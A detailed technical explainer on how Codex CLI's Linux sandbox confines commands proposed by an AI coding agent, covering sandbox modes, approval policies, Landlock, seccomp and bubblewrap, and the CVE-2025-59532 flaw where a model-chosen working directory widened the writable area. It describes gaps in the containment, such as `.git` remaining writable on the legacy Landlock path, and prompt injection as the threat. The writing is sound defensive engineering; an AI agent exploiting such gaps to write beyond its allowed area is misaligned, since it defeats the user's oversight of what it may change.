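# Landlock and seccomp in the Linux sandbox of Codex CLI

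## What does the Linux sandbox in Codex CLI restrict, and with which kernel features?

Codex CLI is OpenAI's open-source coding agent for the terminal. The user describes a task, a language model proposes shell commands and file edits, and Codex carries them out on the user's computer. A Linux program normally has all the rights of the person who starts it, so a mistaken command can delete anything that person could delete. A malicious command can send private files over the internet, and the model may propose one after reading text in which an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection). The Linux sandbox in Codex limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can enforce these limits because every program must go through it to reach a disk or a network card.

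The sandbox is meant to reduce "approval fatigue" by letting routine commands run unattended inside a boundary that the user has accepted beforehand, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation. Willison (2026), announcing his own sandbox tools in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, also calls the simplest safeguard, asking the user before every command, a terrible way to work, because it is slow and people soon approve everything by reflex. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, OpenAI's engineering post of 18 November, describes file and network limits that the user controls on macOS, Linux and Windows. Bolin writes that training and alignment of the model come first, and that the sandbox adds protection in the software around it.

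The sandbox has to restrict both the command that the model issues and the programs it starts. A test runner starts compilers, scripts and sometimes servers, and a package manager may run third-party code. On each platform, every descendant of a sandboxed command inherits the same restrictions, as OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows version.

### The three sandbox modes

The user chooses a mode with a command-line option, in the configuration file `config.toml`, or during a session with the command `/permissions`.

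| Mode | Files | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex can read files. It needs approval to edit them or to run commands. | Off; needs approval |
| `workspace-write` | Codex can read almost anywhere and write in the workspace. | Off, unless the user turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | Codex can read and change whatever the user can. | Unrestricted |

The workspace consists of the current directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Users can add more writable roots, which are directories that sandboxed commands may write inside. Some paths inside a writable root stay read-only. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in a version from about May 2026, lists `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, and the directories `.agents` and `.codex`. Protecting `.git` matters because it can hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs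 automatically on events such as a commit. If a sandboxed command planted a hook there, the hook would later run with the user's full rights. Because `.git` is read-only, `git commit`, which has to write to it, cannot finish inside the sandbox.

`workspace-write` lets commands read almost anywhere, so a sandboxed command can read a private key in the user's home directory just as the user's other programs can. The network ban is the main protection against a command sending that key to a stranger. Setting `network_access = true` alone removes this protection, because it gives commands unrestricted outbound connections. A separate feature, `network_proxy`, can limit that traffic to domains the user lists, but it is off by default and has no effect while the network itself is off.

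"Network off" also applies only to the commands Codex runs. Codex itself still has to reach the model. Its web search tool works separately from the commands, and by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI warns users to treat even these results as untrusted.

The third mode removes the sandbox. OpenAI recommends it mainly when something else provides the isolation, such as a suitably configured Docker container. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff permits only `read-only` and `workspace-write`. It also makes all of `~/development` a writable root, which is convenient but means one bad command could damage any project under that directory.

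### The sandbox and the approval policy

The sandbox mode sets limits that the operating system enforces. A separate setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a small set of known safe ones. Under `on-request`, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it does not ask.

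Any approval policy can be combined with any sandbox mode, and turning off the prompts does not by itself widen what a command can do. An automated job might use `read-only` with `never`, which lets Codex read files and do nothing more, without prompting. With `workspace-write` and `untrusted`, Codex frequently asks about commands that the sandbox would have contained anyway. OpenAI uses "full access" to mean `danger-full-access` together with `never`, and the option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (alias `--yolo`) selects both.

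The usual pairing for local work is `workspace-write` with `on-request`, which Codex recommends at launch if the folder is under version control. For other folders it recommends `read-only`, presumably because a user without version control can't easily undo a bad edit. Under the usual pairing, Codex asks the user before installing a package from the internet, because the installation needs the network. It runs the project's tests without asking, and the kernel stops any test that tries to write to, for example, the user's shell configuration.

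Approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, where the safeguard is the judgement of whoever approved it. The approver can also be a model. With the setting `auto_review`, Codex sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent, which looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the review process fails, the action does not run. The agent reviews only requests that already need approval, so actions inside the sandbox run without review. Willison thinks such checks seem to work well, but points out that they depend on a model judging each action correctly, whereas a sandbox does not. This matters most for small or cheap models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

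### The kernel features

**System calls and file descriptors.** A program has to go through the kernel to use the disk or the network card. It does so with system calls, which are requests to, for instance, open a file, start another program or create a socket (an endpoint for communication). When the kernel opens a file or creates a socket, it returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program then uses to refer to that file or socket. The kernel makes most of its permission checks when it opens a file, and does not repeat them when the program reads or writes through the descriptor. Because all programs depend on system calls, restrictions on these calls apply equally to a shell script, a Python program and a compiled binary.

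**Linux security modules.** Ordinary Linux file permissions distinguish between a file's owner, its group and everyone else. They do not protect the owner's files from a coding agent, because the agent runs as the owner. A Linux security module adds checks at sensitive points in the kernel, such as when a file is opened, and can refuse an action that the ordinary permissions would allow. The best-known modules are SELinux and AppArmor. Their rules usually come from the administrator or the distribution and apply to the whole machine.

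**Landlock** is a security module that lets a process restrict itself without an administrator's help. According to the kernel's documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process first creates a ruleset that declares which kinds of action to deny by default. It then adds rules that allow some of these actions in particular places, and finally enforces the ruleset on itself. In Salaün's example, a rule allows reading and executing beneath `/usr`, and without further rules the process can no longer write there or anywhere else. The process cannot lift the restrictions afterwards, only add to them, and its future children inherit them. This suits an agent well because Codex can impose the limits just before a command starts, and the command cannot remove them. Landlock has since gained rules for network ports, but Codex adopted it for files.

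Seccomp, short for "secure computing", lets a process install a small program, called a filter, that the kernel runs at each later system call to decide whether to allow it. Child processes inherit the filter, much as they inherit Landlock restrictions. The filter can check the system call's number and raw arguments but not which file a path leads to, so it works well for blocking a whole kind of action but poorly for telling directories apart. Codex uses it to refuse the system calls that network connections depend on.

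**No_new_privs.** Some programs gain rights when they start. For example, the `sudo` file is marked setuid, so the kernel runs it as the administrator no matter who launched it. A process can set the `no_new_privs` flag to prevent itself and its descendants from gaining rights this way. Salaün explains that a privileged program unexpectedly run under another process's restrictions might misbehave, and the sandboxed process could exploit the error to do things it has no right to do. Landlock therefore requires the flag from any process without administrator rights. As a result, `sudo` does not work inside the sandbox.

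**User namespaces and bubblewrap.** A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the mounted filesystems. Creating one generally requires administrator rights, except for a user namespace, which an ordinary process can create if the system permits it. The process then has every privilege inside that namespace, but those privileges don't apply outside it. They let the process rearrange the filesystem in a private view without changing what other programs see. Bubblewrap (command name `bwrap`) is a tool that does this. It can show a command the entire filesystem as read-only and then place selected directories on top as writable. Landlock, by contrast, refuses particular actions without changing the command's view of the files. User namespaces expose more of the kernel to unprivileged programs, and therefore to attack. Some distributions restrict them, and OpenAI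 notes that bubblewrap may need an extra AppArmor profile to work on Ubuntu 24.04.

### The present design

On Linux, Codex CLI has always used one mechanism to restrict file access and a separate filter to restrict network access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Landlock restricted file access and seccomp restricted network access in November 2025. In March 2026, version 0.115.0 replaced Landlock with bubblewrap as the default and kept the seccomp filter. Bubblewrap mounts the filesystem read-only, makes the writable roots writable, and then mounts protected paths such as `.git` read-only again. A single layer of Landlock rules could not do this, because once a rule allows writing beneath a directory, no other rule in that layer can withdraw the permission for a subdirectory. Codex also sets `no_new_privs` and installs the seccomp filter,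 so the command runs under both file and network limits.

Bubblewrap is a separate program, so Codex has to find a copy of it. As of 28 April 2026, Codex prefers the first `bwrap` on the system's search path that is outside the current working directory, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the README of the helper program that applies the restrictions. Excluding that directory is sensible because a hostile project could otherwise supply a fake `bwrap`. If the system has none, Codex uses a bundled copy, which needs permission to create user namespaces.

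After the default changed, Landlock was still available in the code of spring 2026 as a legacy option under the setting `use_legacy_landlock`. Anyone with a later release should check that the setting still exists before relying on it. OpenAI's documentation of about May 2026 also gives `codex sandbox landlock` as an alias for the command that tries out the Linux sandbox. Bubblewrap was the default by then, so the alias doesn't show that Landlock is restricting anything.

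## How does Codex start a command inside the sandbox?

Landlock and seccomp restrict the process that calls them. Codex has to reach the model over the network and write its own files, so it can't restrict itself and instead starts a separate process for each command. That process runs the sandbox helper, `codex-linux-sandbox`, which applies the restrictions to itself and then replaces itself with the command. The helper runs once on the Landlock path, which was the default until March 2026, and twice with bubblewrap.

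### From the model's request to the helper

Suppose the model asks to run `cargo test`, Rust's test command, in a subdirectory of the project. Codex first uses the sandbox mode and approval policy to decide whether to run the command in the sandbox. If so, it builds a command line for the helper in the form shown in OpenAI's pull request 9938 (a proposed code change), *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support*, from February 2026. Codex passes the helper the sandbox policy as JSON text and a directory against which to interpret it. The original command follows the separator `--`, which prevents the helper from reading the command's options as its own.

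The policy needs a directory because `workspace-write` makes "the current directory" writable without naming it. In the February 2026 code, this is the session's directory, and Codex sets the command's working directory separately. In the May 2025 code, one directory served both purposes. The separation matters because the model can choose where a command runs, and with a single directory, the command would be allowed to write there.

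Codex also prepares the command's environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. The May 2025 code clears the existing ones and sets only those that the user's configuration allows. When the network is off, it adds a variable indicating this so that a test suite can skip tests that need a connection, but the variable does not itself block network access. Codex gives the command no keyboard input, since some programs would otherwise wait for it forever, and collects the output to return to the model.

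Codex then starts its own executable a second time, under the name `codex-linux-sandbox`. On Linux, the caller chooses the name passed to a new program, and this name need not match the filename. When the executable starts, it checks the name and runs the helper's code instead of the agent's.

### What the helper does before it becomes the command

A copy of Codex's file `landlock.rs` in the third-party package *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, from about May 2026, gives the order in which the helper applies the restrictions. With the final step from the helper's main program, the sequence on the Landlock path is:

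1. The helper works out from the policy which restrictions the command needs.
2. It sets `no_new_privs` on itself.
3. If the policy denies network access, it installs the seccomp filter.
4. If the policy limits writing, it enforces a Landlock ruleset that allows reading everywhere but writing only beneath the writable roots and to `/dev/null`.
5. It calls `execvp`, and the kernel loads the requested program into the same process in place of the helper.

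In the May 2025 code, an error in any of the earlier steps stops the helper before it reaches `execvp`. The seccomp filter doesn't interfere with the steps after it, because it blocks only the system calls on its list, and that list includes neither Landlock's calls nor the one that loads a new program. Once the command is running, the helper is no longer in memory, and the kernel does all the enforcing.

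The helper has to set the `no_new_privs` flag before applying Landlock or seccomp, because both require it from any process without administrator rights. Without this requirement, a user could, for example, install a seccomp filter that made a setuid program's request to drop its administrator rights appear to succeed, and the program would keep running as administrator.

In the May 2025 code, the flag appears only as an option in the Landlock step, which runs after the seccomp filter is installed. The seccomp library presumably set the flag too, or the kernel would have rejected the filter. In January 2026, OpenAI used pull request 9250 to add an explicit call that sets the flag before both restrictions, to avoid permission errors caused by the order of the steps.

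The kernel attaches the `no_new_privs` flag, the seccomp filter and the Landlock ruleset to the running process, not to the program file. They stay in place when the process loads a different program, as in step 5, and the kernel copies them to any child the process starts. The limits therefore also cover a server that a test leaves running in the background.

The command cannot lift these restrictions because Linux has no system call that removes a seccomp filter, releases a process from a Landlock ruleset or clears `no_new_privs`. A process can add another filter or ruleset, but the kernel enforces it together with the existing ones, so adding a ruleset that allows everything would not loosen the restrictions.

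In January 2026 OpenAI also added a step to the Landlock path to protect Git and Codex data. Before applying Landlock, the helper created a user namespace and a private set of mounts, and made paths such as `.git` and `.codex` read-only there. A write then succeeded only if both the mount and the Landlock rules allowed it. The order matters here too, because a process under Landlock's file restrictions can no longer change its mounts.

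### How pull request 1086 changed the launch

In the first Linux version, Codex created a new thread (a strand of execution within its process), restricted only that thread and started the command from it. The command inherited the thread's limits. The rest of Codex kept its normal rights because Linux keeps Landlock and seccomp settings separately for each thread.

Bolin replaced this design in May 2025 with pull request 1086, *fix: overhaul how we spawn commands under seccomp/landlock on Linux*. He considered the thread technique neat but "a bit harder to reason about", and it forced OpenAI to maintain quite different launch procedures for Linux and macOS. On macOS, Codex already started a separate program, Apple's `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, and passed it the policy and the command as arguments. With a helper program, Codex could do much the same on Linux.

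A problem with environment variables finally prompted the new launch method. With Landlock and seccomp in use, clearing all the variables and setting only the permitted ones caused a permission error. According to a comment in the old code, OpenAI had not fully traced the cause. Codex worked around the error by changing individual variables and leaving the rest alone. As a result, a variable that the user's configuration excluded, perhaps one holding a password, still reached the command if it was present in Codex's own environment. This problem is not discussed in the pull request. The new launch method went back to clearing all variables first.

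OpenAI had already built a small helper program for the older Node.js version of Codex. Bolin wanted to keep the newer Rust version as a single file, so Codex starts itself under a second name instead of shipping two programs. As a result, every program that builds on Codex's core library and needs the Linux sandbox must check its name at startup and specify which executable the library should use as the helper. If no helper executable is specified, Codex returns an error and does not run the command.

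Codex checks the name before it starts Tokio, the Rust library that manages its concurrent tasks. The helper should therefore have only one thread when it restricts itself, so no other thread is left unrestricted.

The pull request touched 29 files but left the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter practically unchanged. It also switched the tests to run commands through the new helper. The tests check that a command can list `/bin`, that it can write inside a writable root but not to a temporary file outside one, and that network tools such as `curl`, `ssh` and `ping` fail. The file tests are fairly strong because they cover both an allowed and a forbidden write. The network tests are weaker because they accept any failure, so they would also pass on a machine that lacked the tool or had no internet connection.

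### The sequence with bubblewrap

Bubblewrap has to prepare the command's view of the files before the command starts. Pull request 9938 added it behind an experimental setting, and an extra argument told the helper to use it. After the default changed in March, the sequence had two rounds:

1. Codex starts the helper, as before.
2. The helper starts bubblewrap with a list of the directories to mount and whether each is read-only or writable.
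3. Bubblewrap builds the restricted view and starts the helper again inside it.
4. The inner helper sets `no_new_privs`, installs the seccomp filter and replaces itself with the command.

Bubblewrap also gives the command separate user and process namespaces. According to OpenAI's README of 28 April 2026, bubblewrap adds a separate network namespace if the policy denies network access and Codex is not routing traffic through a proxy. The seccomp filter is then a second barrier to network access. Older versions of bubblewrap cannot start a program under a chosen name, so the helper uses another method to start its second round, according to the README.

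The outer helper must not set `no_new_privs`, because many installations of bubblewrap are setuid and the flag would stop them from gaining the administrator rights they need to create the mounts. The comments in *zerobox-linux-sandbox* give this reason for avoiding the flag unless the seccomp filter or the legacy Landlock path needs it. Installing the seccomp filter before bubblewrap runs would also cause trouble, because the filter blocks a kind of socket that bubblewrap uses to set up a new network namespace.

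If the user allows full network access without a proxy, the inner helper doesn't install a seccomp filter or set `no_new_privs`. The command still runs with `no_new_privs` because bubblewrap sets it once it has the rights it needs.

The order matters just as much when Codex allows network traffic only through its proxy. The helper first starts a bridge that carries traffic from the isolated network namespace to the proxy. Part of this bridge runs over a Unix socket, a channel between processes on the same machine. The helper waits until the bridge is working before it installs a filter that prevents the command from creating its own Unix sockets, so the bridge can still use one.

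### What runs outside the restrictions

The main Codex process runs outside the sandbox. The code applies the restrictions so that "only the child inherits them", and OpenAI's documentation describes the sandbox as a limit on the local commands that Codex runs. The main process, which communicates with the model, reads the configuration and asks for approval, therefore keeps the user's normal rights, and Landlock and seccomp would not contain a flaw in it.

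The proxy bridge's own processes keep running alongside the command. Until April 2026, another process run by the same user could potentially read or change their memory. OpenAI then marked these processes as protected against such access and extended the seccomp filter to refuse two system calls that read and write another process's memory.

Approved commands can also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks a command and the approval policy permits another attempt, Codex can run it again without the helper.

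MCP servers, separate programs that offer the model more tools, appear to start outside the sandbox too. The February 2026 code can send a server the current sandbox policy and the location of the helper, but the server has to apply the policy itself. Bolin's November 2026 post also uses an MCP server as its example of a program to run with `codex sandbox`, which would be unnecessary if Codex already sandboxed the server.

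### Testing a command with `codex sandbox`

The `codex sandbox` command lets a user run a program under the restrictions without involving the model. In the February 2026 code, it starts the same helper in the same way as an ordinary sandboxed command. A third-party guide, *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* (2026), gives this example from June:

`codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile workspace-write -- ./run-tests.sh`

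The names and options have changed between releases (the April README still mentions `codex debug landlock`), so `codex sandbox --help` is a better reference for an installed version. The code from that spring used Landlock only on the legacy path, although the same third-party guide says that Landlock adds file protection on top of bubblewrap where the kernel supports it.

A useful test tries one action that should succeed, such as creating a file in the workspace, and one that should fail, such as creating a file in the home directory. The error message often shows which layer refused the action. A read-only mount produces "Read-only file system", and the seccomp filter produces "Operation not permitted". Landlock normally produces "Permission denied", but ordinary file permissions do too, so it helps to check first that the same action works outside the sandbox.

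OpenAI's README of January 2026 has a more thorough test, which calls the helper directly from the top directory of a Git project. The test tries to write to three places under `.git` and to the Codex configuration file in `.codex`, and all of these writes should fail. It then tries to create an ordinary file, which should work. The test is best run in a throwaway project, because it overwrites the project's real Git configuration if the protection is missing.

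A program that runs successfully in a sandbox test may still behave differently when the model requests it. In the May 2025 code, a test run receives input from the user's terminal, while a command from the model receives none. A program that needs input from the user can therefore work in the test and fail in a Codex session.

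## How do the Landlock rules decide which files a command may change?

On the Landlock path, the sandbox helper enforces a ruleset before the command starts, and the kernel checks the command's attempts to open, create, delete or move files against it. The ruleset has only three kinds of rule, which let a command read everywhere and write in a few places but can't keep `.git` read-only inside a writable project.

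### The three system calls

A process sets up Landlock with three system calls, in this order:

1. `landlock_create_ruleset` creates an empty ruleset. The process states which access rights the ruleset handles, and the kernel returns a file descriptor that refers to the ruleset.
2. `landlock_add_rule` adds a rule. A file rule consists of a directory or a single file, together with the access rights that the process wants to keep there. On a directory, the rule covers everything beneath it.
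3. `landlock_restrict_self` enforces the ruleset on the calling thread. Until this call, the process can do everything it could do before.

Each access right covers one kind of action. Landlock has separate rights for reading a file, executing it, opening it for writing and truncating it (cutting it short, usually to nothing). Other rights cover listing a directory, deleting files and removing directories. There is also a separate creation right for each type of file, such as ordinary files, directories and symbolic links.

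The kernel denies a handled right wherever no rule allows it, and with one exception it does not restrict rights that the ruleset doesn't handle. What a command may change therefore depends on the list of handled rights as well as the rules. A ruleset that handled only opening files for writing would still let a command delete all the user's files. It would also let a command empty them, because a program can truncate a file while opening it only for reading.

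A process has to list the handled rights explicitly because new kernels add more rights. Salaün explains in the kernel's documentation that a system update could break a working program if the new kernel denied actions that the program's developers had never tested. The exception is `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER`, the right to move or link a file into a different directory, which every ruleset denies by default for historical reasons, even if the ruleset doesn't handle it.

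### How the kernel combines rules and layers

To check an action on a file, the kernel starts at the file and goes up through its parent directories to `/`, combining the rights that the rules grant at each level. The ruleset allows the action if the combined rights include every right the action needs.

Rules can therefore only add permissions. A rule on a subdirectory adds to the rule on its parent instead of replacing it, and the order of the rules makes no difference. In a `.gitignore` file, by contrast, a later line can reverse an earlier one.

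When a process that is already under Landlock enforces another ruleset, the kernel adds it as a new layer, and every layer has to allow an action. Suppose Codex lets a test program write in the project and in `/tmp`, and the program then enforces its own ruleset, which allows writing only in `/tmp` and in the home directory. The program can now write only in `/tmp`, the one place both layers allow.

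The kernel accepts at most 16 layers and returns the error `E2BIG` if a program tries to add another. Codex adds one layer per command, so the limit should matter only when many sandboxing programs start one another. Landlock also cannot override ordinary file permissions or another security module, so an action fails if any of them denies it.

A rule applies to the directory itself, not its name. The process opens the directory and passes the file descriptor to the kernel, which attaches the rule to the directory's inode, the filesystem's internal record of it. A symbolic link in the project that points to a file elsewhere gives a command no extra rights, because the kernel follows the link and checks the real file's location.

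This design made moving files difficult, since a file that moves to another directory comes under different rules. The first version of Landlock refused all such moves. Salaün (2022), in a message to other kernel developers, called this one of Landlock's most annoying limitations and proposed the `REFER` right to lift it. The kernel now allows a move only if the file gains no rights.

### The ruleset that Codex builds

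The copy of `landlock.rs` in *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, from about May 2026, contains the whole ruleset in about twenty lines of Rust. They do the following:

| Step in the code | Effect |
|---|---|
| Select Landlock ABI version 5 | Codex works with the 16 filesystem rights that this version defines. |
| Select best-effort mode | On an older kernel, the Landlock library leaves out rights that the kernel does not support. |
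| Handle all 16 rights | The kernel denies each of them wherever no rule allows it. |
| Add a rule for `/` with the reading rights | Commands can read files, list directories and execute programs anywhere. |
| Add a rule for `/dev/null` with all rights | Commands can write to `/dev/null`. |
| Add a rule for each writable root with all rights | Commands can create, change, move and delete files beneath these directories. |
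| Enforce the ruleset and check the result | If the kernel has enforced none of it, the helper returns an error and does not run the command. |

A Landlock rule allows writes to `/dev/null` because many scripts send unwanted output there to discard it. Without the rule, a harmless command such as `make > /dev/null` would fail before `make` started.

In `read-only` mode there are no writable roots, so Codex skips that step, and a command can write only to `/dev/null`. If the policy allows writing to the whole disk, Codex doesn't create a ruleset at all.

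The rules for `/` and the writable roots all allow executing files, so Landlock doesn't limit which programs a command can start. A command can compile a new program in the project and run it, which a coding agent often needs to do.

Commands may only read from other devices. A command that tries to open `/dev/tty`, the user's terminal, for writing gets an error, although it can still print through the output channels it inherited from Codex. Programs that create shared memory in `/dev/shm` can fail for the same reason. These failures may look like bugs in the program because the error message doesn't mention Landlock.

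The kernel documentation of October 2026 describes Landlock up to ABI version 12, but a newer kernel doesn't make this ruleset stricter. Version 9, for instance, added a right for connecting to Unix sockets by path. Codex's ruleset doesn't handle that right, so Landlock doesn't restrict those connections.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana starts Codex in `/home/ana/shop` in `workspace-write` mode. The writable roots are then `/home/ana/shop` and `/tmp`. Her home directory, `/home/ana` (`~`), is outside both.

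A command first overwrites the source file `~/shop/src/cart.py`. It needs the rights to open the file for writing and to truncate it. The kernel finds no rule on the file or on `src`, but the rule on `shop` grants both rights. The write succeeds if Ana's ordinary permissions also allow it.

Next, a command tries to append a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that her shell runs whenever it starts. Appending requires the right to open the file for writing. The kernel finds no rule on `.bashrc`, `/home/ana` or `/home`, and the rule on `/` allows only reading and executing, so the kernel returns the error `EACCES`, which most programs report as "Permission denied". Creating or deleting a file in the home directory fails with the same error.

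The command can read `~/notes/ideas.txt` because the rule on `/` allows reads across the whole disk. Ordinary file permissions still apply, so it can't read files that only the administrator may read.

Finally, a command renames `/tmp/report.txt` to `~/shop/report.txt`. It needs the `REFER` right on both directories, the right to remove a file from `/tmp`, and the right to create one in `~/shop`. The move must also not give the file any new rights. Codex allows everything beneath both roots, so Landlock allows the rename.

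The rename can still fail with `EXDEV`, usually shown as "Invalid cross-device link". Many systems keep `/tmp` on a separate filesystem, and Linux cannot rename a file between filesystems, with or without Landlock. The `mv` command then copies the file and deletes the original, and the ruleset allows both steps. Kernels that support only the first version of Landlock block every rename between directories.

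Moves and links that cross the edge of a writable root have different results, even when all the directories are on one filesystem:

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move `~/shop/report.txt` to `~/report.txt` | `EACCES` | No rule allows creating files in the home directory. |
| Move `~/todo.txt` to `~/shop/todo.txt` | `EACCES` | No rule allows removing files from the home directory. |
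| Copy `~/todo.txt` to `~/shop/todo.txt` | Succeeds | The command only reads the original. |
| Create a hard link in `~/shop` to `~/.bashrc` | `EXDEV` | The file would become writable under its new name. |

A hard link is a second name for the same file. If the kernel allowed the link in the last row, the command could change Ana's shell configuration through a name inside the project. The check on moves and links is meant to prevent commands from gaining access this way. When an attempt would trigger both `EACCES` and `EXDEV`, the kernel returns `EACCES`.

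The rights to create and remove files apply to a directory's contents, not the directory itself. A command that tries to delete `~/shop` can therefore remove everything inside it, but gets `EACCES` when it tries to remove the empty `shop` directory, because that would change its parent directory, `/home/ana`. Landlock doesn't prevent the loss of the project's files, and Ana would need a backup or a remote copy of the repository to recover them.

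### Why Landlock cannot keep `.git` read-only

Adding a rule that allows only reading beneath `~/shop/.git` does not protect the hooks in `.git`. When a command tries to change a file there, such as `~/shop/.git/config`, the kernel finds the right to read on `.git`, continues upwards, finds the right to write on `shop` and allows the write. The extra rule has no effect because the rule on `/` already allows those reads.

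Landlock's design causes this, so Codex can't fix it by writing the rules differently. Justin Suess described the same case in a proposed kernel change, *Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT* (November 2025). If a ruleset makes `/a` writable and `/a/b` read-only, `/a/b` ends up writable because it inherits the permission from `/a`.

Salaün recommends giving rights to separate directories instead of nested ones, for example making `~/doc` read-only and `~/tmp` writable. A Git project normally has its sensitive directory inside the one that the user wants to change, and Codex has to work with that layout.

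In mid-2025, Bolin's pull request 1765 let the sandbox policy include a list of read-only paths, such as `.git`, for each writable root. The macOS sandbox enforced the list, but Bolin deferred support for projects where `.git` is a file that points to the real Git directory elsewhere. On Linux, the Landlock code used only the directory from each writable root and ignored the list, and the May 2026 copy still does. The policy could therefore describe `.git` as read-only while Landlock let commands write to it.

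In January 2026, OpenAI added read-only mounts to the Landlock path to close this gap, but the mounts needed a user namespace. Where the system did not allow one, pull request 9250 made Codex skip the mounts and continue with Landlock alone, which left `.git` writable again. OpenAI later removed the mounting step from this path.

#### A second layer with a list of siblings

Since every layer must allow an access, a second ruleset could take away rights that the first one allows. For example, Codex could enforce a second layer that allows writing in `/tmp` and in `src`, `tests`, `README.md` and every other item in the project except `.git`. The kernel would then refuse changes to `.git`, because no rule in the second layer covers it. It would also refuse to let a command create a missing `.codex` directory.

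Some ordinary work would fail too. To create a file directly in `shop`, a command needs a right on `shop` itself, and the second layer can't allow that right without also passing it down to `.git`. Without that right, a build could still change existing files in `src`, but it would get `EACCES` when creating a lock file or an output directory at the top of the project.

Many editors and formatting tools would also fail on existing files at the top level. They save a file by writing a new version under a temporary name and renaming it over the old one, which requires the rights to create and remove files in `shop`. If Ana's editor, running outside the sandbox, replaced `README.md` this way while a command was running, the command could no longer write to the file, because the rule would still apply to the old inode and the new file would have a different one.

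Codex could rebuild the list for each command, but that wouldn't help with anything created after the command started. To protect a path several levels down, it would need a similar list for every directory along the way. Common tools would then fail in the sandbox for reasons that are hard to explain to users, who might turn the sandbox off.

#### A proposed change to the kernel

Suess's proposed change would solve the problem inside Landlock. A process could mark a rule with a new flag, and the kernel would ignore the rights from parent directories for that location and everything beneath it. A sandbox could then make the home directory writable and still protect `~/.bashrc` and `~/.ssh`.

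The flag also has to stop a command from moving the protected directory. Suess (2026) points out in version 8 of the proposal that a sandboxed program could otherwise rename the directory before exiting, and the next sandbox would then protect the wrong path. This would matter for Codex, which creates a new sandbox for each command. The kernel would therefore refuse to move or remove the protected directory or any directory above it. In the example that comes with the proposal, `/` is writable and `/a/b/c` is protected, so a command can create `/a/good` but can't rename `/a`.

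Suess sent version 9 of the proposal in June 2026 and expected the flag to become part of ABI version 11. But in the October 2026 documentation, ABI version 11 adds a different feature, and the only flag for rules suppresses log entries. The proposal had evidently not been accepted by then. Even if it is accepted, Codex would have to change its code to use the flag.

### Why this path rejects policies that restrict reading

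A user may want to block all access to some files, such as a directory of customer data. Codex's Landlock ruleset can't do this because it starts by allowing commands to read everything beneath `/`, and no later rule can remove that permission. For the same reason, the ruleset can't block writes to `.git` once it has allowed writes to the directory that contains it.

Landlock itself can restrict reading. A program can leave out the rule for `/` and allow reading only in the directories it needs. This is hard for a coding agent because even a simple command needs to read its own program file, shared libraries, system settings and often a language's installed packages. If one of these is missing from the list, the command fails. Even with a complete list, Landlock could not hide a single directory inside an otherwise readable project.

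In early 2026, the Linux code had only a comment saying that somebody should add the missing read restrictions, so a policy that limited reading would have had no effect. In February 2026, Bolin added such policies to Codex in pull request 11387, with a choice between full read access and a list of readable directories. He also made sandbox types fail closed if they couldn't enforce the list, so that they would not silently give a command more access than the user intended.

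Later that month, OpenAI made the bubblewrap path enforce these policies in pull request 12369, *support restricted ReadOnlyAccess in bwrap* (2026). Bubblewrap can start with an empty filesystem and add only the readable directories, so the command can't access the rest. On the Landlock path, the helper still rejects these policies in the copy from May 2026. It returns an error stating that the legacy Landlock backend does not support restricted reading, and the command does not run.

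Codex policies have since become more detailed. OpenAI's pull request 14173, *preserve split filesystem semantics in linux sandbox* (12 March 2026), gives an example with a writable directory `/code`, a read-only `/code/.git` and an inaccessible `/code/secrets`, inside which `/code/secrets/tmp` can be writable again. Bubblewrap can enforce this by mounting one directory over another in the right order, but a single Landlock ruleset can't, because access granted to a directory also applies to everything inside it. The pull request makes Codex reject policies that the Landlock code path can't represent safely.

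By about May 2026, according to the sandbox helper's README, Codex had limited Landlock to policies equivalent to the older, simpler model and kept all others on bubblewrap. The ordinary `workspace-write` mode belongs to the older model, so a user who selects the legacy path for it should assume that commands can write to `.git`, and test whether it is protected before relying on that.

### CVE-2025-59532: the wrong writable root

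The kernel enforces whatever ruleset it receives and cannot check whether Codex chose the right directories. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed a vulnerability in how Codex made this choice. Versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a working directory chosen by the model as the writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session, according to *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV.

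In Ana's case, a command run in `/home/ana` could have received a ruleset that made her whole home directory writable. It could then have appended to `~/.bashrc` even with Landlock working correctly, because the rule for the writable root covered that file. By choosing the working directory, the model could effectively influence the limits meant to contain it. Prompt injection makes this especially dangerous, because an attacker could use it to influence that choice.

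The entry rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.6 out of 10. The flaw allowed a command to write files wherever the Codex process itself had permission, and to run other commands through those files. The block on network access still worked. On Linux, this is because the seccomp filter doesn't depend on any directory.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex CLI 0.39.0 and in version 0.4.12 of the Codex extension for code editors. Codex now bases the limits on the directory where the user started the session, converts that path to its standard form and checks it before use. The database classifies the fault as improper input validation. According to the published description, the fault was in the code that configures the sandbox, so a kernel update would not have fixed it.

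Tests of the enforcement alone would probably have missed this fault. The file tests from May 2025, for example, could pass even when Codex chose the wrong root. To catch it, a test would have to start a session in one directory, run a command from another and check that the second directory stays read-only.

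## What does each Landlock ABI version add, and which kernel does it need?

The kernel determines how much of Codex's Landlock ruleset takes effect. Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13, in 2021, with 13 filesystem rights, and later kernels added more features. Each kernel reports what it supports as a single number, the ABI version. An application binary interface (ABI) is the set of calls and constants a compiled program uses to communicate with the kernel. OpenAI wrote the Codex ruleset for version 5, which needs Linux 6.10. On older kernels the ruleset protects less, and on the oldest ones it also blocks some harmless operations.

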